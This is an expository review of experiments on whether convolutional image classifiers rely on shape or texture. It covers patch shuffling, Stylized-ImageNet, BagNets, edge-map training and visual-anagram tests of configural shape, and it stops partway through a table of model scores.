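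Training can greatly affect how much accuracy a network keeps when images are shuffled. The ResNet-50 with modern training has the same architecture as the standard one but kept 62 per cent of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Its developers trained it for 600 passes through the data instead of 100 and altered the images more heavily, for example by erasing random rectangles or replacing them with pieces of other photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these alterations resemble the test, so the network may partly have become used to images with blocks in them. Modern training doesn't guarantee the improvement. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional networks with elaborate training, kept only 24 and 22 per cent.

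By this measure, people rely on local shape much less than the standard ResNet-50 does, but this doesn't necessarily mean they use it less. A small loss can mean that an observer ignores a cue, or that the observer can manage with what is left of it or with another cue. For example, a person who sees a shuffled image of a dog may recognise it from one ear or work out how the pieces fit together.

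### Whether the removals are equally strong

The losses from the filter and the shuffle are comparable only if both transformations remove similar amounts of information. Burgert and colleagues checked their transformations with two measurements of texture and two of shape. For texture, they measured how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the image consists of fine detail. For shape, they compared the edges of the altered and original images, position by position. A score of 1 means no measured loss.

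The bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture score and 0.80 of the shape score. The 6 by 6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape score and all of the texture score. So the filter removed about half of the measured texture, while the shuffle removed more than four fifths of the measured shape. A network that depended equally on shape and texture could easily lose more from the shuffle.

The scores can't correct for this difference, because they aren't on a common scale. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that moving a whole image five pixels sideways sharply lowered the shape scores, although the object was as easy to recognise as before. A shape score of 0.18 therefore doesn't mean that 82 per cent of the useful shape has gone. The texture scores can't reflect any fine detail that the shuffle adds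 along the edges of the patches, because Burgert and colleagues cap them at 1.

Those edges themselves cause part of the loss in accuracy. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the thin lines where patches met in a shuffled image and laid them over the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 0.540 of its accuracy with the lines alone and 0.069 after the real shuffle. With a 4 by 4 grid, it kept 0.809 and 0.548. The lines alone therefore produced between two fifths and half of the loss. For the ResNet-50 with modern training on the 4 by 4 grid, they produced about four fifths of it, since the model kept 0.870 of its accuracy with the lines alone and 0.837 after the shuffle.

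Burgert and colleagues point out that the lines also interrupt contours, so the effect is not entirely an artefact. They are right about the standard network, but 0.276 probably overstates that network's dependence on local shape.

### A comparison at matched damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to put the removals on one scale. Their index measures how well simple image statistics still separate the categories after an alteration:

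1. Divide each image into 21 overlapping regions of three sizes, and measure the strength of its patterns at several scales and directions in each region and colour channel.
2. Using only unaltered images, find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Compute $J$, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories.
4. Apply the same combinations to the altered images and compute $J$ again.

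The index is then

$\text{SDI} = 1 - J_{\text{altered}} / J_{\text{clean}}$

If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues altered the images in two ways, each at many strengths. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour. They disrupted shape by warping the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, instead of cutting it into blocks. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested, including a ResNet-50, kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

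The objection about unequal strength is sound, but their own result doesn't overturn the local-shape reading, because they changed both transformations as well as the method of comparison. At one fixed setting, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64.1 per cent of its accuracy after blurring and 72.3 per cent after warping. Three of the other four convolutional networks also lost more from blurring. So the new transformations may account for much of the reversal.

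Gaussian blur also softens the edges of small parts. Burgert and colleagues found that it left 0.66 of the shape score, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter. Warping bends parts but keeps them joined, so an eye may still look like an eye. A network that relied on small shapes could therefore lose more from blurring than from warping. Jiang and colleagues attribute this same pattern to texture.

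The index also has a weakness in its second step, which uses up to 512 combinations of measurements but only 800 images. $J_{\text{clean}}$ comes from the same 800, so some of the original separation may be due to chance, and almost any alteration to the images would reduce that part. Jiang and colleagues say their conclusions depend on the transformations, networks, images and measurements they chose.

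Kim and colleagues raise another objection after repeating their comparison of differently trained ResNet-50 networks with the suppression method. Networks taught to answer by shape moved towards texture, and networks trained on distorted textures showed no significant change. This would be a serious fault in a test of preference. It is harder to interpret in a test of reliance, because training on altered images can make a network better at coping with damaged ones. A network could answer by shape more often and still lose less accuracy when its shape cues are disrupted.

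The standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80 per cent of its accuracy on these 16 categories when a filter removes roughly half of the measured texture, so it doesn't need all the fine surface detail to tell a dog from a chair. The results in this section don't settle whether shape or texture matters more to a standard convolutional network.

Burgert and colleagues also tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which require harder distinctions, such as telling one breed of dog from another. Average relative accuracy was 0.62 after the texture filter and 0.24 after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The shuffle lowered accuracy more than the filter in 88 per cent of classes, so a few unusual categories don't explain the overall result. But the filter reduced relative accuracy by nearly twice as much as it had with 16 categories, probably because many of the finer classes differ in coat or surface.

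### Where local shape ends and texture begins

Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. Geirhos and colleagues define it more broadly, so a picture filled with bottles also counts as a texture. If each bottle is 50 pixels wide, a 6 by 6 shuffle cuts most of them apart. The shuffle would then destroy a texture but be recorded as a loss of local shape.

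A 6 by 6 patch shuffle also disrupts much of what the conflict experiment counted as texture, which style transfer represents with Gram matrices. These matrices ignore position, so shuffling changes them only where the area a filter covers crosses a patch boundary. In the upper layers, that area is wider than a 37-pixel patch, so it nearly always crosses one.

The bilateral filter has the opposite problem, because it can leave texture in the image. A cheetah's dark spots have clear edges against its pale fur, so a filter that preserves edges will keep many of them. A network that recognised cheetahs only by their spots could then do well on the filtered images and appear to rely little on texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can leave features that people still see as texture, and that the shuffle doesn't remove all shape.

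Kim and colleagues distinguish texture from local shape by repetition. Texture is a pattern that recurs throughout patches of different sizes, such as a cheetah's spots, while local shape is a distinctive structure that occurs once, such as its eye. An iPod and a comic book, for example, are both rectangles but differ in the structures inside the outline. The shuffle and the filter each affect both spots and eyes, so neither separates texture from local shape.

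Repetition seems to affect how much a class depends on local shape. Corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls were among the classes that depended on it unusually little. Each has a repeating pattern, and a small patch can contain several repetitions. Shuffling the patches impaired recognition of most classes much more. If the network only counted small repeated patterns, shuffling should have had less effect, even allowing for the lines between patches.

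The most plausible reading is that the standard network depends heavily on structures a few dozen pixels wide. Geirhos and colleagues called these structures texture, in contrast to the outline of a whole object, while Burgert and colleagues called them local shape, in contrast to fine surface detail. If so, the two papers' results conflict less than their titles do.

### Medical and satellite images

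The researchers originally wanted to compare models trained on everyday photographs with models trained on satellite images, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the four work. Conflict images work only for everyday photographs, but satellite images can also be blurred or shuffled.

Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite images. The collections have different numbers of classes, which makes guessing easier in some than in others, so they adjusted relative accuracy for chance:

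$\text{relative accuracy} = (A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}) / (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}})$

With ten classes, chance is 0.1. A network that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 then has a relative accuracy of $0.4/0.8$, or 0.5.

For everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most, while the texture filter and greyscale had little effect. When the researchers removed two cues together, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. For medical images, by contrast, greyscale greatly reduced accuracy in most collections, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions, where colour helps with the diagnosis. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. The texture filter moderately reduced accuracy on tissue and blood cells but had little effect on images of retinas and skin.

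Classifiers relied most on texture when sorting satellite images. The filter substantially reduced accuracy in all five collections, and greyscale also reduced it noticeably. Many of the classes are types of land, such as fields and residential areas, which have a typical surface pattern but no typical outline.

Most of the networks for everyday photographs had already been trained on ImageNet, while those for medical and satellite images started from random weights. This complicates the comparison, so Burgert and colleagues repeated the satellite tests with networks first trained on ImageNet. Losses from the texture filter or greyscale shrank by up to 20 per cent, and losses from shuffling grew by up to 7 per cent. The overall pattern remained, so earlier training explains only part of the contrast.

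In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022), Ge, Xiao and colleagues trained separate networks on images that kept only an object's shape, texture or colour. On 12 ImageNet classes chosen for their distinctive shapes, the shape network reached 90 per cent accuracy and the colour network 71 per cent. On 17 classes chosen for their colours, the shape network reached 70 per cent and the colour network 82 per cent. The choice of classes made these results likely, but colour also contributed most on a standard set of bird photographs that the researchers had not selected for colour. *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification* (2022) reports that even different sets of skin lesion images favour different features.

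These results are evidence against a fixed texture bias in convolutional networks. The same architecture learns to rely on shape, colour or texture depending on what distinguishes the classes in its training images. The results are weaker evidence about which attribute a network uses when several would work, because if only colour distinguishes two skin conditions, for example, any accurate classifier has to use colour.

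## Training after texture stops predicting the label

If a network learns whatever separates its training classes, it can rely on texture to classify ImageNet photographs only if small surface details are nearly enough to tell the 1,000 classes apart. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested whether they are by building networks that cannot take in an object's overall shape and measuring how many photographs these networks still labelled correctly.

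### How far small patches go

These networks, the BagNets, are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace most of the 3 by 3 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines the numbers at a single position and takes in nothing from its neighbours. The responses in the last layer therefore depend only on patches 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide, depending on the version, while the whole image is 224 pixels wide. A BagNet then classifies the image in three steps:

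1. Describe each patch by 2,048 numbers.
2. Multiply these numbers by a set of weights for each class, which gives the evidence for that class from that patch alone.
3. Average the evidence over all patches, and answer with the class that has the highest average.

For class $c$ and $P$ patches, the score is

$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$

where $f(x_p)$ is the description of patch $p$ and $w_c$ holds the weights for the class. Like a Gram matrix, this sum ignores position, so the layout of the patches cannot affect the answer. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle does.

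Researchers often report ImageNet results as top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring answers. (Top-1 accuracy counts only the highest.) Geirhos and colleagues report top-5 accuracies of 86.4 per cent for 33-pixel patches, 80.3 for 17-pixel patches and 70.0 for 9-pixel patches, compared with 92.9 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Five random guesses would succeed 0.5 per cent of the time. The smallest version's accuracy is surprising because a 9-pixel patch covers less than a five-hundredth of the image.

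The patches contain more than texture. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the ones that gave the most evidence, they found beaks for flamingos, keys for typewriters and lettering for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, they often found human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A beak is a local shape, and the fingers aren't part of the fish. The BagNets therefore show that small local cues of any kind, not just texture, are nearly enough for ImageNet.

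Standard networks appear to use many of the same patches. Brendel and Bethge blanked out the 100 small squares that were most informative to the 33-pixel BagNet, about 13 per cent of each image. ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.29. Blanking out squares chosen by four methods that analyse ResNet-50 itself lowered it less, to between 0.38 and 0.55. For the much deeper ResNet-152, the average was 0.39 after the BagNet-based masking, so it may use larger regions.

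The earlier classifier that received only Gram matrices did even better. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a top-5 accuracy of 87.7 per cent, against 88.6 for the full VGG-19. But its matrices came from the last pooling layer, where each response can depend on a region about 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole image. Unlike BagNet features, the matrices could therefore describe whole objects.

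Geirhos and colleagues also cite *Texture and art with deep neural networks*, a 2017 review by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, for the finding that networks can still classify photographs that have lost their overall layout after being rebuilt from their Gram matrices. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent on such pictures, although people find many of them very hard to recognise. The comparison favours the network because the rebuilt pictures preserve the statistics that a VGG network computes.

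### Giving every photograph the texture of a painting

Training puts little pressure on a network to learn overall shape when local cues are enough to classify most images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which they expected those cues to no longer predict the label. They repainted each photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434.

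The step-by-step style transfer behind the conflict images would have taken far too long for 1.3 million photographs, so they used a faster method called AdaIN. It passes the photograph and the painting through a network and computes the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each filter's responses over all positions. It then gives the photograph's responses the painting's mean and spread:

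$F'_{im} = \sigma_i^{\text{painting}} \, \frac{F_{im} - \mu_i^{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_i^{\text{photo}}} + \mu_i^{\text{painting}}$

Suppose a filter's responses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on the painting. A response of 4 on the photograph is two standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes $5 + 3 \times 2 = 11$. The strong responses stay in the same places in the image, which preserves most of the large contours, while the colours and surface patterns come from the painting. A second network turns the altered responses back into an image. The conflict images were made with a different method, so a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet can't do well on the conflict test merely by getting used to one kind of stylisation.

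Because the painting is random, one lemur may have the brushwork of a landscape and the next that of a portrait, and neither texture indicates a lemur. In the weighted rule for cats and elephants, suppose that half the cats now have $t = +1$ and half have $t = -1$, and likewise for the elephants. The totals for the two kinds of cat are $w_s + w_t$ and $w_s - w_t$, and both must be positive. This requires $w_s > |w_t|$, a constraint that ordinary photographs did not impose. Weights of 0.9 for shape and 0.1 for texture still label every image correctly, but weights of 0.1 and 0.9 now get half of them wrong.

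Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to check that the local cues were gone. The table shows top-5 accuracy (%) for each combination of training and test images.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 16.4 | 82.6 |
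| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 | 4.2 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 | 2.5 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 |

The 9-pixel BagNet's accuracy falls from 70.0 to 10.0 per cent, while ResNet-50 still reaches 79.0, so classifying the new images requires information from larger regions. Part of the BagNet's drop comes from changes to small contours, which repainting redraws along with the texture. The 33-pixel BagNet still gets almost half of the images right, which suggests that a network can do quite well on Stylized-ImageNet with medium-sized pieces, without learning the complete outline.

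ResNet-50 scored 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs after training on the paintings, but only 16.4 per cent on the paintings after training on photographs. A likely reason is that the first network was trained on thousands of styles, so it could handle photographs as one more style.

According to the experiment's appendix, the networks had already trained on ImageNet before training on the paintings, so some of the 82.6 per cent could be left over from the earlier training. Probably not much of it is, because the 9-pixel BagNet had also trained on ImageNet first, and after its training on paintings it labelled only 10.9 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly.

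ResNet-50's shape bias on the conflict images rose from 22 to 81 per cent. The architecture had not changed, so the difference came from the training images, as it did with the medical and satellite collections.

### Accuracy, detection and damaged images

The full title of the 2018 paper adds that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Geirhos and colleagues tested this with four versions of ResNet-50.

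| Training images | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (%) | Object detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

For the detection score, each network served as the first stage of a system that draws boxes around objects in a separate set of photographs, Pascal VOC. The corruption error comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression. It is the network's error on each kind of damage as a percentage of AlexNet's error, averaged over all 15 kinds.

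Networks trained on both kinds of image did better at object detection and on damaged photographs. Geirhos and colleagues expected the improvement in detection because the boxes in that task follow the outlines of objects. They attribute the improvement on damaged photographs to the stability of shape, since noise, rain and snow easily disturb a texture but leave an outline mostly unchanged.

The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet does not fit this account well. It had a shape bias of 81 per cent, but its accuracy fell by 16 points, it was no better at object detection, and it did slightly worse on the corruption benchmark. The improvements came from training on stylized images and ordinary photographs together.

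The gain in ImageNet accuracy is only 0.59 points, or 295 of the 50,000 validation photographs, and it came after the network had gone back to training on ordinary photographs for another 60 passes through the data. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, later tested the same networks on stylised images from 16 categories. Accuracy was 91.0 per cent before the extra passes and 45.0 per cent after them, compared with 37.1 per cent for a standard ResNet-50. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy had therefore lost most of what it learned from the paintings, so its gain is weak evidence that deciding by shape helps.

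Geirhos and colleagues also tested the networks on an older set of distortions for which they had human results. The network trained only on paintings did better than the standard one on every distortion except blur, including noise and reduced contrast, and sometimes came close to people. It had not trained on any of these distortions. It showed the same weakness on the corruption benchmark, where its error was lower than the standard network's on Gaussian noise (71.2 versus 79.8) but higher on out-of-focus images (88.8 versus 74.7).

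They suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that the network recognises overall shape. Blur removes fine texture first and leaves the general outline visible, so a network that used the outline should cope with blur fairly well. Training on paintings and photographs together removed most of the problem, reducing the error for 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, including out-of-focus images. The error rose only slightly for the other two, zoom blur and changed brightness.

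### Shape preference without the paintings

Repainting an image is also an extreme form of data augmentation, the common practice of altering training images so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. Training a network on thousands of styles per class might by itself make it robust to noise or fog, in which case its preference for shape would be a by-product of the training rather than the cause of the robustness.

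In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations by teaching shape in another way. They used an edge-detecting network to turn photographs into white contours on black, which keep an object's shape but remove its surface detail. If relying on shape is what makes a network robust to corrupted images, training on these edge maps should make it robust too.

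The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes and a small network, ResNet-18. One network trained only on photographs. The others trained first on altered images, then on altered images and photographs together. The altered images included edge maps, stylised photographs, edge maps repainted in the style of paintings, and half-and-half blends of those repainted edges with the original photographs. All the networks labelled about 87 per cent of undamaged photographs correctly.

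The table gives each network's answers to 100 of the original conflict images and its average accuracy on damaged photographs. The shape bias column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6 |
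| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the network's shape answers but left it slightly less robust to image damage than the network trained only on photographs. Training on the blended images produced the most robust network, though it gave fewer shape answers than any other network trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variation in style makes networks more robust and that the shape bias is mostly an unrelated by-product.

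Their argument relies on counts of shape answers, and the results differ somewhat under the usual shape-bias ratio. By that measure, the network trained on stylised photographs has the strongest shape bias, because it gave almost no texture answers. The edge-map network still has a higher shape bias than the blended one, at 75 per cent against 63, yet its robustness is poor and the blended network's is the best. The conclusion therefore holds with either measure, but the contrast is smaller with the ratio. With only 100 images, small differences between the ratios mean little.

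The pattern held for larger networks and other architectures. ResNet-50's accuracy on damaged photographs was 58.0 per cent with ordinary training, 52.2 with edge maps and 78.2 with stylised photographs. Yet the network trained on edge maps gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs (164 against 141, out of 400). With 200 classes, adding edge maps to stylised training again raised the number of shape answers and lowered robustness. Styles taken from other training photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

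The experiment shows that a preference for shape is not enough to make a network robust. A defender of the shape explanation could reply that edge maps teach a fragile kind of shape recognition. A network trained on thin, clean lines may fail when noise adds false edges or blur removes real ones. People's use of shape may be less fragile, and the experiment can't rule this out.

Mummadi and colleagues also asked how much a network has to relearn. They kept every filter in the photograph-trained network fixed and retrained only the scale and shift that its normalisation layers apply to each filter's responses. Retraining these on blurred images raised accuracy on blur from 43.0 to 77.3 per cent. Retraining them on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400.

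They infer that ordinary training already produces features for shape and features that withstand damage, but gives them little weight. In the cat and elephant rule, the network can increase $w_s$ without learning to detect $s$ from scratch. But rescaling responses throughout a deep network can also create new combinations of features, so some of the improvement may come from new learning.

### One architecture trained in 48 ways

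Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a general relation between shape bias and performance. Earlier comparisons had often mixed architectures, so a correlation might have come from the architecture rather than the bias. They collected 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they had been trained, and tested them all on the same computer system with the same image processing. These included networks trained with stylised images, many other kinds of augmentation, and adversarial training.

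The clearest result was that networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. The 2018 title would lead one to expect the opposite. Outside the adversarially trained group, shape bias had no significant correlation with robustness to damaged or unusually difficult photographs. It had a moderate correlation with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylised images, which makes sense because such pictures lack the textures of photographs.

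Three of the networks illustrate that shape bias was unrelated to robustness. The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.21 and labelled 41.1 per cent of the ImageNet-C images correctly. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 0.81 and scored 39.8 per cent. A network with a modern training recipe had a shape bias of 0.17 but scored 50.0 per cent.

Among the adversarially trained networks, performance first rose with shape bias and then fell. The networks that did best on sketches and similar images, and those that best resisted adversarial changes, had a shape bias of around 0.5. Stronger adversarial training changes many things besides shape bias, so this pattern doesn't show that a balance of cues caused the good results. Gavrikov and Keuper say that their correlations can neither prove nor exclude a causal role for shape. But the correlations make it unlikely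 that raising shape bias reliably improves classifiers in general.

Kim and colleagues note that recent studies still disagree about whether shape or texture drives performance. They attribute part of the disagreement to the hard-to-recognise cues in the conflict images, but shape bias can also mislead here because it is a ratio. If a better training method raised a network's shape answers from 10 to 12 per cent of the conflict images and its texture answers from 40 to 60 per cent, the network would recognise shape more often, but its shape bias would drop from 20 to 17 per cent. The negative correlation between shape bias and accuracy is therefore compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate ResNet-50 networks tend to recognise both cues better.

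### Labels for both cues

Stylized-ImageNet treats texture as a distraction, although texture is often useful. A lemon and an orange have similar outlines, and a fur coat can have the outline of a poncho. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, therefore took the texture from a second training photograph and kept both labels. For an image with the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon, the target is

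$y = 0.8 \, y_{\text{chimpanzee}} + 0.2 \, y_{\text{lemon}}$

so the network should assign 80 per cent of its probability to "chimpanzee" and 20 per cent to "lemon". The networks also trained on the original photographs.

This raised ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 76.4 to 76.9 per cent, and ResNet-152's from 78.6 to 79.8. Labelling the same mixed images by shape alone gave 76.2 and 78.6, so the images helped accuracy only when the labels reflected both cues. Li and colleagues also doubled the length of ordinary training to check whether the extra computation explained the gain. ResNet-50 stayed at 76.4, but ResNet-152 reached 79.1, which accounts for almost half of its improvement.

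The method seems to teach both shape and texture, as intended. ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches rose from 23.8 to 28.4 per cent, about the same as with shape labels alone. On photographs of materials such as fabric and glass, it rose from 74.6 to 75.8 per cent, whereas shape labels alone lowered it to 73.3. Texture labels alone did best on materials, at 79.2 per cent, but hardly helped with sketches.

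ResNet-50's corruption error fell from 75.0 to 67.5 when it was taught to use both shape and texture, but balanced use of the two cues may not explain the gain. Li and colleagues also combined the answers of two networks, one trained with shape labels and one with texture labels, and the pair had a corruption error of 68.6. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without teaching both cues to a single network. Both networks in the pair had trained on restyled images, which fits the augmentation explanation, although combining two networks often reduces errors by itself.

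## The same patches in a different arrangement

A network trained on paintings usually gives the shape class for a conflict image, but it may have recognised only a part of the shape. For the cat with elephant skin, one pointed ear is enough to favour "cat", and it would be enough even if the ear were attached to a paw. Configural shape is the arrangement of an object's parts. Moving the mouth above the eyes in a photograph of a face changes the configural shape, although every part still looks normal.

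A network can have a high shape bias without using configural shape. It can give the shape answer from a single part, and Kim and colleagues pointed out that its score also rises when it gets worse at recognising texture. A test of configural shape has to change how the parts are arranged while keeping the parts the same.

### Scrambled parts and sawtooth edges

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) ran a series of tests on AlexNet and VGG-19. They first filled 40 silhouettes, 20 of man-made objects and 20 of animals, each with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's top answer, out of 1,000 labels, matched the shape for 5 images, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. The network gave the texture class a higher probability than the shape class for 23 images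 and a lower one for 17. Those 17 included 14 of the man-made objects but only 3 of the animals.

The next tests removed the original texture. VGG-19's top five answers included the correct label for 2 of 20 glass figurines, 2 of 40 outline drawings and 20 of 40 black silhouettes. When the same silhouettes were white on black, the number fell from 20 to 7.

Based on VGG-19's mistakes, Baker and colleagues proposed that the network recognises short pieces of contour without registering how they fit together. For example, one silhouette showed a bear drawn mostly with straight lines. People recognised it easily, but VGG-19's answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall.

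The experiment used six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. One version rearranged the parts of each silhouette, which kept most of the local contours but destroyed the overall form. The other kept the overall form but gave it a sawtooth edge. One group of ten people wrote down what they saw in the rearranged silhouettes, and another group of ten did the same for the sawtooth ones.

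| | Ordinary silhouettes | Parts rearranged | Sawtooth edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, correct label in top five | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, one second of viewing | 97% | 23% | 92% |
| People, unlimited viewing | 95% | 37% | 97% |

The human figures for ordinary silhouettes come from the first group and from 24 other objects. VGG-19 missed only one of the rearranged images, the shirt, and its answers for that image included "sweatshirt". Baker and colleagues conclude that these networks encode local shape, such as the curve of a short piece of contour, but do not represent global shape at all.

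The evidence for local shape is good, but six images are too few to support "at all". A hammer's head identifies it wherever the handle is, so the network may not have needed the arrangement to recognize these objects. The correct label's probability was also about 2.3 times higher, on average, for the whole silhouettes than for the rearranged ones. The sawtooth edge also adds a misleading cue. VGG-19 often labeled the sawtooth images as curly-haired dogs, such as poodles, presumably because the jagged contour resembled fur.

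### Animals with the lower half flipped

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used a larger set of animal silhouettes. They cut each one across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, so that an animal's head might face left while its legs faced right. York University, where Elder works, calls the altered silhouettes "Frankensteins". According to a trade-press summary, eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, the Frankensteins confused people but not the convolutional networks.

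Flipping the lower half of a silhouette repeats the earlier contrast with a simpler alteration that leaves nearly all of the contour intact. It doesn't work for every silhouette. An animal seen from the front, for example, is roughly symmetrical, so the flip changes very little.

The test also shares a limitation with the scrambled hammers. Rearranging the image doesn't change the correct label, so the only evidence that a network is sensitive to arrangement is that it makes more mistakes. Those mistakes can have other causes, such as an unnatural join at the animal's waist. A test in which the arrangement determines the correct answer would avoid this problem.

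### A wolf and an elephant from the same 16 squares

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair contain the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. One set of pieces, for example, forms a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

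The pictures come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. Geng, Park and Owens had shown in 2024 that such a model can make visual anagrams, and Doshi and colleagues adapted their method:

1. Choose two animals and a random way to rearrange a 4 by 4 grid of squares. The description asks for a painting of the animal "with simple black paint texture on a grey background".
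2. Start with an image of pure noise. Have the model estimate which noise to remove to make the image look more like a wolf.
3. Rearrange the squares of the same noisy image, and have the model estimate which noise to remove to make this version look more like an elephant.
4. Put the squares of the second estimate back in the original order, add the two estimates together, and use the total to remove some noise.
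5. Repeat until the picture is clear, enlarge it with a second diffusion model to 256 by 256 pixels, and cut it into 16 squares. The original order gives the wolf and the other order gives the elephant.

If $z$ is the current noisy image, $\Pi$ is the rearrangement and $\Pi^{-1}$ reverses it, the combined estimate in step 4 is

$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}}(z) + \Pi^{-1}\left(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}(\Pi(z))\right)$

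Each step therefore makes the picture look more like a wolf in one arrangement and more like an elephant in the other. The same curved black stroke might become part of the wolf's back in the first and part of the elephant's trunk in the second.

The two finished pictures contain the same pixels, so they have the same colours and the same patterns within each square. The networks' inputs match slightly less well, because the researchers crop each picture to its central 224 by 224 pixels before testing, which removes a 16-pixel strip from every side. The two arrangements have different squares along the border, so different squares lose their edges.

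### Counting only complete pairs

The nine categories are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. For networks that output a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers give each category the highest score among its classes, then take the category with the highest score as the network's answer.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a model names both pictures correctly. For $N$ pairs,

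$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$

where $c_i$ is 1 if both answers for pair $i$ are correct and 0 otherwise. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 9 chance on each picture, and therefore a 1 in 81 chance on the pair, or 1.2 per cent.

The main test has 72 pairs, one for each ordered choice of two different animals ($9 \times 8 = 72$). If a model's answers don't depend on arrangement at all, it gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair, because they have the same pieces. If that answer is always one of the pair's two animals, the model labels 72 of the 144 pictures correctly, an accuracy of 50 per cent, but its Configural Shape Score is zero because it never gets both pictures in a pair right. A model that labels 100 pictures correctly must get both pictures right in at least 28 pairs, since only 72 of its correct answers can be in different pairs. It can get both right in at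 most 50 pairs, so its score is between 39 and 69 per cent.

A model can't raise this score merely by getting worse at recognising texture, as it can with shape bias.

### Similar accuracy, different scores

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table gives some of the models' scores, with the number of complete pairs each percentage implies. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on unlabeled images. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are vision transformers trained to match images with captions.

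| Model | Complete pairs out of 72 | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 1 | 1.4% |
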